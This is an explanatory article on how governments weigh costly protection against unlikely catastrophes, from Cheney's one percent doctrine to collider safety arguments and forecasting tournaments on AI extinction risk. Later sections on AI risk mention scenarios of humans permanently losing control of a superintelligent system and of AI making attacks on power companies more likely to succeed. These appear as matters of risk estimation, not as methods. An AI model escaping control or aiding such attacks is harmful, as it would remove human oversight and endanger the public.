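# Proportionate response to uncertain, low-probability threats from advanced technology

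## What makes a response proportionate

Governments, companies and other organisations often have to decide how much to do about a danger that will probably never materialise. A terrorist group might acquire a nuclear weapon, a laboratory might release an engineered virus, or operators might lose control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The harm could be enormous, and its probability seems small, though nobody has good evidence of how small. A response to such a danger is proportionate when it reduces the risk enough to justify its costs and side effects, given what people know at the time. Economists, lawyers, engineers and security officials judge this by different methods, which can lead to very different conclusions about the same danger.

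The best-known attempt to set a single rule for proportionate response dates from November 2001. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, was briefing Vice President Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, on reports that Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist in Kandahar a few weeks before the attacks of 11 September. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, who described the scene in his book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) and read it aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview of the same title, Cheney said the response should not depend on finding a preponderance of evidence. If there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build or develop a nuclear weapon, he said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

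Cheney's proposal to treat small risks of disaster as certainties responded to a real problem. *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, a magazine excerpt from Suskind's book, reports that he spoke of a new type of threat, a "low-probability, high-impact event", which the country did not yet have a way of handling. Intelligence agencies normally gather evidence until it supports a conclusion, and only then does the government act. With a terrorist nuclear weapon, conclusive evidence might not arrive until the explosion. An official who waited for a preponderance of evidence, meaning better than even odds, would do nothing about a 40% chance of losing a city. Officials do make this kind of mistake. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an essay on how US agencies judge regulations, calls ignoring such dangers a common policy response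 and notes that the Supreme Court has in some circumstances let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

### Pricing a small chance

A threat is a possible source of serious harm, whether from an opponent's intent, an accident or a technology's own behaviour. Risk is a narrower idea. The official US definition, which the emergency management agency FEMA reproduces, combines the likelihood of an unwanted outcome with its consequences. The Department of Energy similarly combines the probability that a hazard will cause harm with the amount of harm. A terrorist group with a sympathetic physicist is a threat, but the size of the risk depends on how likely the group is to cause harm and how much harm it would cause.

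Probability here means the chance that a stated event happens within a stated period. Cheney gave no period, and his 1% was the chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda, which is several steps short of a bomb going off in a city. Loss means the total harm if the event happens. Analysts usually express it in money. They convert deaths to money using the value of a statistical life, a sum per death averted derived from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying.

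Multiplying the probability by the loss gives the expected loss. Nobody ever suffers an expected loss as such: a country with a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion will lose either nothing or $1 trillion. The $10 billion that comes out of the multiplication is an average over many such gambles, and its use is in comparing one gamble with another. Risk reduction, finally, is the fraction of the expected loss that a protective measure removes, by making the event rarer or by making it less damaging. The benefit of a measure is then

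benefit = probability × loss × risk reduction

and the simplest economic test is whether this exceeds the cost.

Suppose a hypothetical threat has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss within ten years, and a measure that costs $20 billion in total would halve that chance. This example leaves out discounting, the practice of counting future sums for less than present ones. Whether officials judge the measure worthwhile then depends on how they treat the 1% probability.

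| Probability used | Expected loss | Loss the measure removes | Balance after the $20 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (threat ignored) | $0 | $0 | −$20 billion |
| 1% (face value) | $10 billion | $5 billion | −$15 billion |
| 100% (Cheney's rule) | $1 trillion | $500 billion | +$480 billion |

The danger and the measure are identical in all three rows. Because the formula multiplies by the probability, replacing 0.01 with 1 raises the spending a threat can justify 100-fold, whatever the loss or the measure. The distortion is smaller for likelier threats (treating a 20% chance as certain inflates the budget only fivefold), so it is worst for the unlikely threats the rule was meant to address. The rule as Cheney worded it doesn't cover a threat just below the threshold, at 0.9%.

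Rounding the probability down to zero is also a mistake. Officials who did so would reject another measure that halved the probability for $2 billion, even though it would be worth $3 billion more than it cost. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* defends the middle row by arguing that assuming great harm can be as shortsighted as assuming none, though it admits that choosing a probability is inexact and somewhat arbitrary.

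There is a case for spending somewhat more than the middle row. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, accepts that spending money against a small chance of complete disaster makes sense, and compares it to buying smoke alarms and insurance. People who insure a house pay more, on average, than they get back, because they want to avoid ruin. For the same reason, a government might pay more than $5 billion for the measure in the example. But the comparison with insurance does not justify a factor of 100. Under Cheney's rule, a household with a 1% chance of fire would be willing to pay the full price of the house for its policy.

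### Where the one per cent doctrine fails

The formula weighs a threat against the cost of acting on it, which Cheney's rule leaves out. According to Jeremy Waldron's 2008 review of Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books, Sunstein's main objection is that the doctrine "does not say enough about the costs" of acting. Another review of the book, in City Journal, gives the example of a cargo ship that might be carrying a smuggled nuclear weapon. Applied strictly, the rule would require the United States to close its borders, which might itself cause thousands of deaths by deepening poverty around the world. Sunstein calls such side effects substitute risks. Waldron's own example is the invasion of Iraq, which in his account killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis and tied down the army that the doctrine would have needed for threats elsewhere.

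A rule that officials must treat a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty can lead to contradictory orders. If closing the ports or invading a country has a 1% chance of setting off a catastrophe of its own, officials must treat that as certain too. The rule then requires them both to take the action and to refrain from it.

Officials who treat every 1% threat as certain have no way of ranking threats, so somebody has to pick which ones count. Petzold (2006), in *Summer Reading*, and Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, both noticed that the administration never applied the rule to climate change, although even a determined sceptic would have to put the chance of serious harm above 1%. No government could have applied the rule evenly. If there were a hundred separate threats, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, on average one would strike. Treating them all as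 certain would justify spending up to $100 trillion on protection, most of a year's output of the world economy. Waldron describes a smaller case from 2003, when soldiers filled Grand Central Station partly because of a suspicion, which came to very little, that al-Qaeda was hiding messages in the pixels of photographs.

The one percent doctrine also removes the reason to investigate. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind described it as separating analysis from action and making mere suspicion the standard. Petzold pointed out that almost any hunch has a 1% chance of being right, and that further research is superfluous once a hunch meets that threshold. Waldron notes that people who sincerely thought Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the odds at perhaps one in three or one in five. Those odds were already far above 1%, so the doctrine called for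 no further inquiry.

The United States responded to the Pakistani scientists much more modestly than the rule suggests. *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, a chronology by a former CIA officer, records that Pakistani intelligence detained members of the scientists' organisation at American request on 23 October 2001, before Cheney made his remark. Tenet flew to Pakistan to press President Musharraf, who first answered that "men in caves can't do this" but agreed within the hour to act. The organisation's head, Bashiruddin Mahmood, was re-arrested in November and confessed to the campfire meeting. He had drawn bin Laden a very rough sketch of a nuclear device and told him that a weapons programme would be too hard for his group. Bin Laden asked what would happen if he already had the nuclear material.

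The suspicion of contact was correct, but the danger of a working bomb remained much harder to judge. The burdens of arrests, interrogations and a diplomatic visit were so small compared with the harm of a nuclear attack that a 1% chance, taken at face value, would easily have justified them. These measures also produced the analysis that Cheney had set aside. A proportionate response often begins with low-burden measures that reveal how large a threat is.

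### Known odds and unknown odds

The invented example assumes a 1% probability. A fire insurer can estimate such a figure because thousands of houses burn every year, but nobody had comparable data on al-Qaeda's nuclear weapons programmes. Decision theorists therefore distinguish risk with known odds from deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would yield them. Phillips-Robins traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1937 that there is no basis for calculating any probability for some questions, such as the prospect of a European war or the obsolescence of a new invention. Some people respond to deep uncertainty with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protection before anyone has proved harm.

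Phillips-Robins thinks deep uncertainty is incoherent in practical policymaking. He draws on the economist Milton Friedman, who held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, whatever they say. Someone may insist that the chance of an attack on the New York subway tomorrow is unknowable, but she still takes the train, and she would not if she thought the chance was substantial. Similarly, when a government decides whether to buy a protective measure, its choice implies a judgment about whether the threat is likely enough to justify it.

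That argument is right that people have to choose, but the commuter's behaviour shows only that she puts the risk below some ceiling. It does not give a figure that anyone should multiply by $1 trillion, and it is not evidence that her ceiling is correct.

A stated probability can also hide how uncertain it is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a guess of 99.99% for the chance of an AI catastrophe, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It also reports the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, that every such figure is a wild guess and that the danger is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Some guesses refer to human extinction, others to the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), "10%" can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty. Putting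 that 10% into the formula as though it came from an insurer's tables gives an answer far more precise than the knowledge behind it.

### The economist's test and the court's

So far, "proportionate" has been used in the economic sense, meaning that benefits must exceed costs. Courts, especially in Europe, use the word for a different test when a government restricts someone's rights. The measure must be suitable, meaning it can advance a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning no milder measure would work equally well. And it must not be excessive, meaning the burden on the people it affects must be reasonable relative to what it achieves.

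The legal proportionality test partly resembles economic analysis. Asking whether a milder measure would work is like cost-effectiveness analysis, in which an agency sets a target and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. The last stage weighs gains against burdens, much as an economist would. But a judge starts with the few people who bear the heaviest burden. An economist adds up gains and losses across the whole population, so a small benefit to each of many millions can outweigh the ruin of those few.

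Petzold applies the doctrine to the prison camp at Guantánamo. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a certain detainee would release cyanide gas in a subway. Detaining him does little harm compared with a mass killing, so a calculation that left out the value of his liberty would favour holding him for life. A court would ask whether surveillance would work as well, and whether a state may imprison ninety-nine harmless people to stop one attacker. Waldron takes the doctrine further, to the torture of a suspect who has a small chance of knowing where a bomb is. International law forbids torture outright, so the question of proportionality does not arise.

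A measure can also pass the legal test and fail the economic one. If the $20 billion in the example bought radiation detectors for ports, it would affect hardly anyone's rights, and a court would have little reason to object. But the detectors would still cost four times what they were worth at a 1% probability. Only the economic test can show how much to spend, while the legal test limits what a government may do to particular people, even when the benefits exceed the costs.

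### What advanced technology adds

New technologies make every term in the formula harder to estimate, beginning with the probability. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that forecasters start from base rates, the frequency of similar past events, and that the base rate for human extinction is zero. The essay calls this only mild comfort, since the past is a limited guide to what a new machine or organism can do.

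Any estimate of a threat can also go out of date quickly. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compares AI to the rise of the market economy in Europe. That took about two centuries, but he expects AI to bring changes of similar size in perhaps less than a decade. If a regulator needs five years to study a danger and write a rule, the technology may no longer exist by the time the rule is finished.

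The number of people with access to a dangerous technology matters because their small individual chances of causing a disaster add up. Mahmood told bin Laden that weapons-usable nuclear material required a billion-dollar infrastructure, and that expense keeps the number of possible nuclear attackers low. The number could be far higher for a danger that needs only software or modest laboratory equipment. If 10,000 people could each cause the $1 trillion loss, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so within ten years, the combined probability would be about 1%, as in the example. If 100,000 people had the same ability and the same individual chance, it would be nearly 10%.

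The cost of restricting a useful technology includes the benefits lost. If the $20 billion measure also delayed a medicine worth $30 billion to patients, its total cost would be $50 billion. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, expects AI to bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he complains that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He has a commercial interest in that argument, though most of his essay is about the dangers of AI. The benefits he expects are also forecasts, and deserve the same scrutiny as forecasts of harm.

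Irreversible harm is the hardest factor to add. Societies have made most technologies safer by trial and error. When a boiler explodes, engineers find out why and build a better one. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, fears a case in which this method is unavailable. If developers build superintelligence without more robust ways of aligning it with human intentions, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", according to Axios. A country can recover from a $1 trillion loss and prepare better for the next one, but there would be no second attempt after a permanent loss of control. An average over many gambles is therefore a poor guide to such a risk.

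## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

The expected-loss formula needs a probability, even for disasters that have never happened. People estimate it from how often similar things have happened, from a model of the causes, or from expert judgement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call these inductive, deductive and subjective estimates. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that none of the three gives a reliable probability of AI causing human extinction.

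### Counting similar cases

A reference class is the set of past events from which a forecaster takes a frequency. A car insurer might use all the drivers in one city, narrowed by age and type of car. The choice of class matters little for car accidents, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different dataset might change the estimate by 20%. It matters more in politics. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, each of which happens at a different rate.

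Forecasters have tried to estimate the probability of extinction caused by AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps predict whether developers will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which forecasters are most unsure about.

Even plentiful data may not include events as large as the one being estimated. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a roughly constant factor. Extending this trend to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years.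 But titotal advises readers not to take that number very seriously. The trend holds over about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend bent slightly downward, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times smaller. The slope also changed considerably during the 50 years.

The same kind of extrapolation works for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can infer how often large ones happen from the way frequency falls with size. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, cite an annual probability of roughly one in a billion for a large impact. The extrapolation is credible because large rocks obey the same unchanging laws as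 small ones, whereas terrorists and engineers change their methods. Even for asteroids, titotal notes, nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect one.

### Calculating from causes

When there are no past cases, a forecaster can list the steps that lead to the disaster, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Rose Hadshar, in an overview written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He gave a 65% chance that advanced AI systems able to plan and act strategically would be feasible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that people would then have strong incentives to use them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 65% chance that some systems would then seek power in ways that did enormous damage, such as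 more than $1 trillion. Multiplying the four gives about 14%.

Breaking the problem up this way shows other people which step they disagree with. But each of the four numbers is still a judgement, and multiplying them can make errors worse. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had assumed six stages, with a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. With an 80% chance at each stage, the estimate would have been 26%.

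Models of AI progress also rest on much weaker assumptions than models of asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to predict how much computing power a human-level system would need, which assume it would have to perform about as many computations as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, it wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

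Particle physics has far better models, and physicists have used them to calculate the chance that an experiment would destroy the Earth. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States, and later the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, might do so. Among other things, they feared that a collider could create a black hole or produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe, many at much higher energies, and the Moon and the stars have survived.

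Ord and colleagues think people misread the results of such calculations. A physicist who puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion has calculated the chance on the assumption that the reasoning is sound. To get the overall chance, one must also allow for the possibility that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the disaster, and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed. Ord and colleagues illustrate the formula with an unnamed safety report, and the same figures can describe an imaginary collider.

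| | Chance of this being so | Chance of disaster if so | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |
| Argument flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Total | | | just over 1 in a million |

The total is about 1,000 times the physicist's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw. With the world population of 6.5 billion that Ord and colleagues use, the expected number of deaths rises from about 6.5 to about 6,500. The correction matters only when the calculated probability is very small. It would hardly change a figure of 10%.

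A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and retraction catches only conspicuous errors. Skilled people make mistakes even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium.

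The safety argument for RHIC also had a flaw. Physicists had used an argument of around 30 steps to put the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year.

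So the flaw was real, and repairing it produced an even more reassuring bound. That bears on the weakest part of the formula, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total for the imaginary collider would be only about 2 in a billion. The answer depends on this number, which someone still has to guess. For the LHC, they worked backwards. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

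When an estimated probability is tiny, almost all the remaining risk is that the argument behind it is mistaken, so a second, independent argument reduces the risk much more than a smaller estimate would. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. He and Steven Giddings gave several arguments for its safety in their 2008 analysis. They argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. If that were wrong, the holes would probably keep an electric charge, in which case any danger would already have been evident from those made by cosmic rays. If that were wrong as well, any holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments are fully independent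 and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. Arguments that share some of their physics are less independent, so the chance that they are all flawed is higher.

One objection is that a flaw might just as easily mean that the danger is smaller than the physicist thought. Ord and colleagues agree that this can happen in general, but when the original estimate is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to certainty, such as Yampolskiy's 99.99% for an AI catastrophe. Another objection is that nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that because there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to end the world, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

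### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When neither counting nor calculation works, estimates have to rely on judgement. The most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were split roughly equally between specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions about politics and economics. Participants first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other. FRI offered prizes for good explanations.

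Rewarding accuracy was harder, because no forecaster would survive to be paid for correctly predicting extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) had proposed supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with measures of how well forecasters predict each other's judgements. The tournament used one such method, reciprocal scoring, for questions about the years after 2030.

The participants gave very different estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (counting any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction).

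| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A spread this wide would make the formula nearly useless for many decisions. Suppose experts disagreed as much about the hypothetical $1 trillion threat from the previous section. Halving the chance would be worth $1.25 billion if the chance were 0.25% and $60 billion if it were 12%, so the $20 billion measure would cost far more than it was worth at the low estimate and far less at the high one.

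Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since embarrassment over a wrong forecast was so far off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later attempt to narrow the gap, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

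One hint about whom to believe was that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median was 0.088%. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat the experts at this mainly by predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their success may show only that they know how their friends think. The experts were also an unusual sample. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of them dropped out, against 19% of superforecasters, and that about 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in extinction risks.

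The wording of the question may matter even more than who answers it. FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 2%. When it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. An FRI employee said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but he expected it to be smaller for superforecasters and experts, who are more used to probabilities.

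### The case for keeping these numbers out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor regard the tournament as the best exercise of its kind, but they conclude from it that governments should not rely on such forecasts. Their objection is partly political. A private company may act on its own guesses, but in a liberal democracy, officials who restrict people's freedom owe those people reasons they could accept. A ban on releasing AI models openly would burden companies and their users, and the government could justify it only by pointing to guesses.

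Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could make up for a missing explanation in forecasts of extinction, even though people trust weather forecasters without checking their equations. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always states the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so she calls a one-in-a-million risk a 1% risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores differ very little even there. Chance variation in how events turn out far outweighs this difference. To have a 95% chance of ranking the better forecaster first, judges would need about a hundred million scored forecasts under the logarithmic rule, which punishes confident mistakes severely, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

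The figure of a hundred million questions assumes that the two forecasters predict different events. If they predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic rule, with the other assumptions unchanged. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. A habit of overstating rare dangers is therefore easier to detect than the essay claims, provided that someone assembles enough rare events. The problem of reference classes still supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because those 1,000 questions would be about things like coups and dam failures, and a forecaster who did well on them might have no special insight into AI.

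Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone with a wide range in mind therefore has reason to report the higher end. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that other biases might lower estimates, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. They would still let governments use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can eventually check.

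### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all with answers known by 2025. Forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which they did that July. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

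Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the questions. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer the superforecasters' figures if one uses any, but it doesn't show that the experts' 3% was right. FRI found practically no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and how much long-run risk they predicted. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

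The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average forecast would hide both. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, both groups expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had about nine months earlier. They were responding to new evidence, but evidence of how powerful AI will become is weaker evidence of whether it will kill people. In a later round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, FRI asked about an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, and also about smaller harms and losses from cybercrime. FRI can score forecasts on the smaller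 questions soon enough for the results to be useful.

### What a refusal to give a number leaves in place

As Phillips-Robins argued, a government that rejects every estimate still reveals a judgement about the risk when it decides whether to act. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the launch in 1986 without large statistical trials to support them. On this account, rough and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and nobody can avoid them when doing nothing is one of the options.

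Narayanan and Kapoor also make judgements about probability. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a ceiling of roughly 0.015%. Stating a figure at least lets other people dispute it, whereas two officials can agree that a risk is "negligible" while their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

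The unreliability of forecasts is also a reason to doubt low estimates. Suppose an official has an argument that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million, and is 99% sure the argument is sound. If she would put the chance at 10% without it, the flawed-argument formula gives an overall figure of about 0.1%, or 1,000 times her original one. The weakness of everyone else's forecasts doesn't justify confidence in her own. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whether or not the risk is real.

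Ignorance does not justify a high number either. titotal imagines asking a man who knows nothing about volcanoes how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to erupt catastrophically in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Someone who would put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% if her argument failed needs a reason for that number, just as she would for one in a million.

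### Building an estimate from scenarios

Since 2025 several research groups have tried to replace the single guess about AI risk with a model that combines smaller, better-informed guesses. They borrow methods from nuclear engineering. A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as a melted reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a loss of coolant, and traces what might happen next. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a landmark study of reactor safety that used both to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened.

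*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes how Malcolm Murray and his colleagues adapted this approach to AI in 2025. They choose a concrete scenario and estimate how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. In an invented example, twenty criminal groups a year try to shut down a power company. Each has a 50% chance of getting in, then a 20% chance of escaping notice and then a 10% chance of disabling the equipment, so one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If a success costs $500 million, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If an AI system raises the chance of each step by half, the success rate rises to about 3.4% and the expected loss to almost $340 million a year.

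Murray and his colleagues ask experts for a range at each step instead of a single figure. They turn the answers into probability distributions, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these to produce a distribution of annual losses. This method has advantages over asking for the chance of doom. A security specialist can know something about how often intruders escape notice. Estimates can start from historical attacks and draw on tests of AI systems for evidence about particular steps. Anyone can also see which step most affects the result and would be worth blocking.

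Test results do not directly give the chance that a real attacker succeeds, so experts have to use their judgement at every step. Most models also assume that the quantities are independent, which is the mistake titotal thinks Silver made. But an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these connections is laborious, because ten quantities have 45 possible pairs. Bayesian networks can represent how each quantity depends on others, but the number of probabilities that experts must supply grows very quickly with the size of the network.

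An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so nobody can check estimates of their probability in the same way. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for the outcomes that would test a model means waiting for what the model was supposed to help prevent. They suggest partial checks, such as testing whether the conclusions hold when doubtful inputs are changed. Some researchers use language models as simulated experts because human experts are scarce and expensive, but this is circular, since the systems being assessed would help produce the assessment.

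A model built from selected scenarios also omits the risk from all other scenarios. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on thought that many current models may therefore give only lower bounds on the total risk. Even cybersecurity models cover only some of the possible scenarios, and for loss of control over AI, there are no past cases to suggest which scenarios are missing.

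*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of the missing scenarios. The US government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, but that exercise doesn't cover how likely the attacks are. Carpenter and colleagues would have one team regularly write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and an independent team of insurance underwriters estimate both the likelihood and the losses. They expect the underwriters to temper the writers' wilder ideas and also reveal neglected dangers. The method can uncover disasters that nobody had imagined, but it cannot assign a probability to those that remain unimagined, which may make up much of the danger from a new technology.

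Comparing several imperfect models can still be useful. Two models might give very different estimates of the annual damage from AI-assisted attacks, yet both predict that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. An agency could use that ranking to decide how to spend a fixed budget, but not how large the budget should be.

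## Weighing the cost of protection against the risk it removes

An official can often make a good decision with a poor estimate of a threat's probability. She only needs to know whether the threat is likely enough to justify a particular measure, and she can calculate that threshold before consulting any forecasters.

### The break-even probability

A measure breaks even when its benefit (probability × loss × risk reduction) equals its cost. Solving for the probability gives

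break-even probability = cost / (loss × risk reduction)

A $20 billion measure that would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss is worth its cost only if that chance is above $20 billion / ($1 trillion × 0.5), or 4%. If one official puts the chance at 0.1% and another puts it at 2%, they disagree by a factor of 20, but both should reject the measure. The calculation does not help when estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they would with a spread like the one among the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

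The same equation can be solved for the risk reduction, which is often just as uncertain. At a probability of 1%, the $20 billion measure would have to remove 200% of the expected loss to break even. No measure can remove more than 100%, so at that probability it isn't worth buying even if it works perfectly.

The cost and the probability must cover the same period. A cost of $20 billion over ten years is $2 billion a year, which makes the break-even probability 0.4% a year. An analyst who compared the ten-year cost with a one-year probability would overstate the break-even probability by a factor of ten. If the formula gives a figure above 100% for a single year, the event would have to happen more than once a year for the protection to break even.

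### The value of a statistical life

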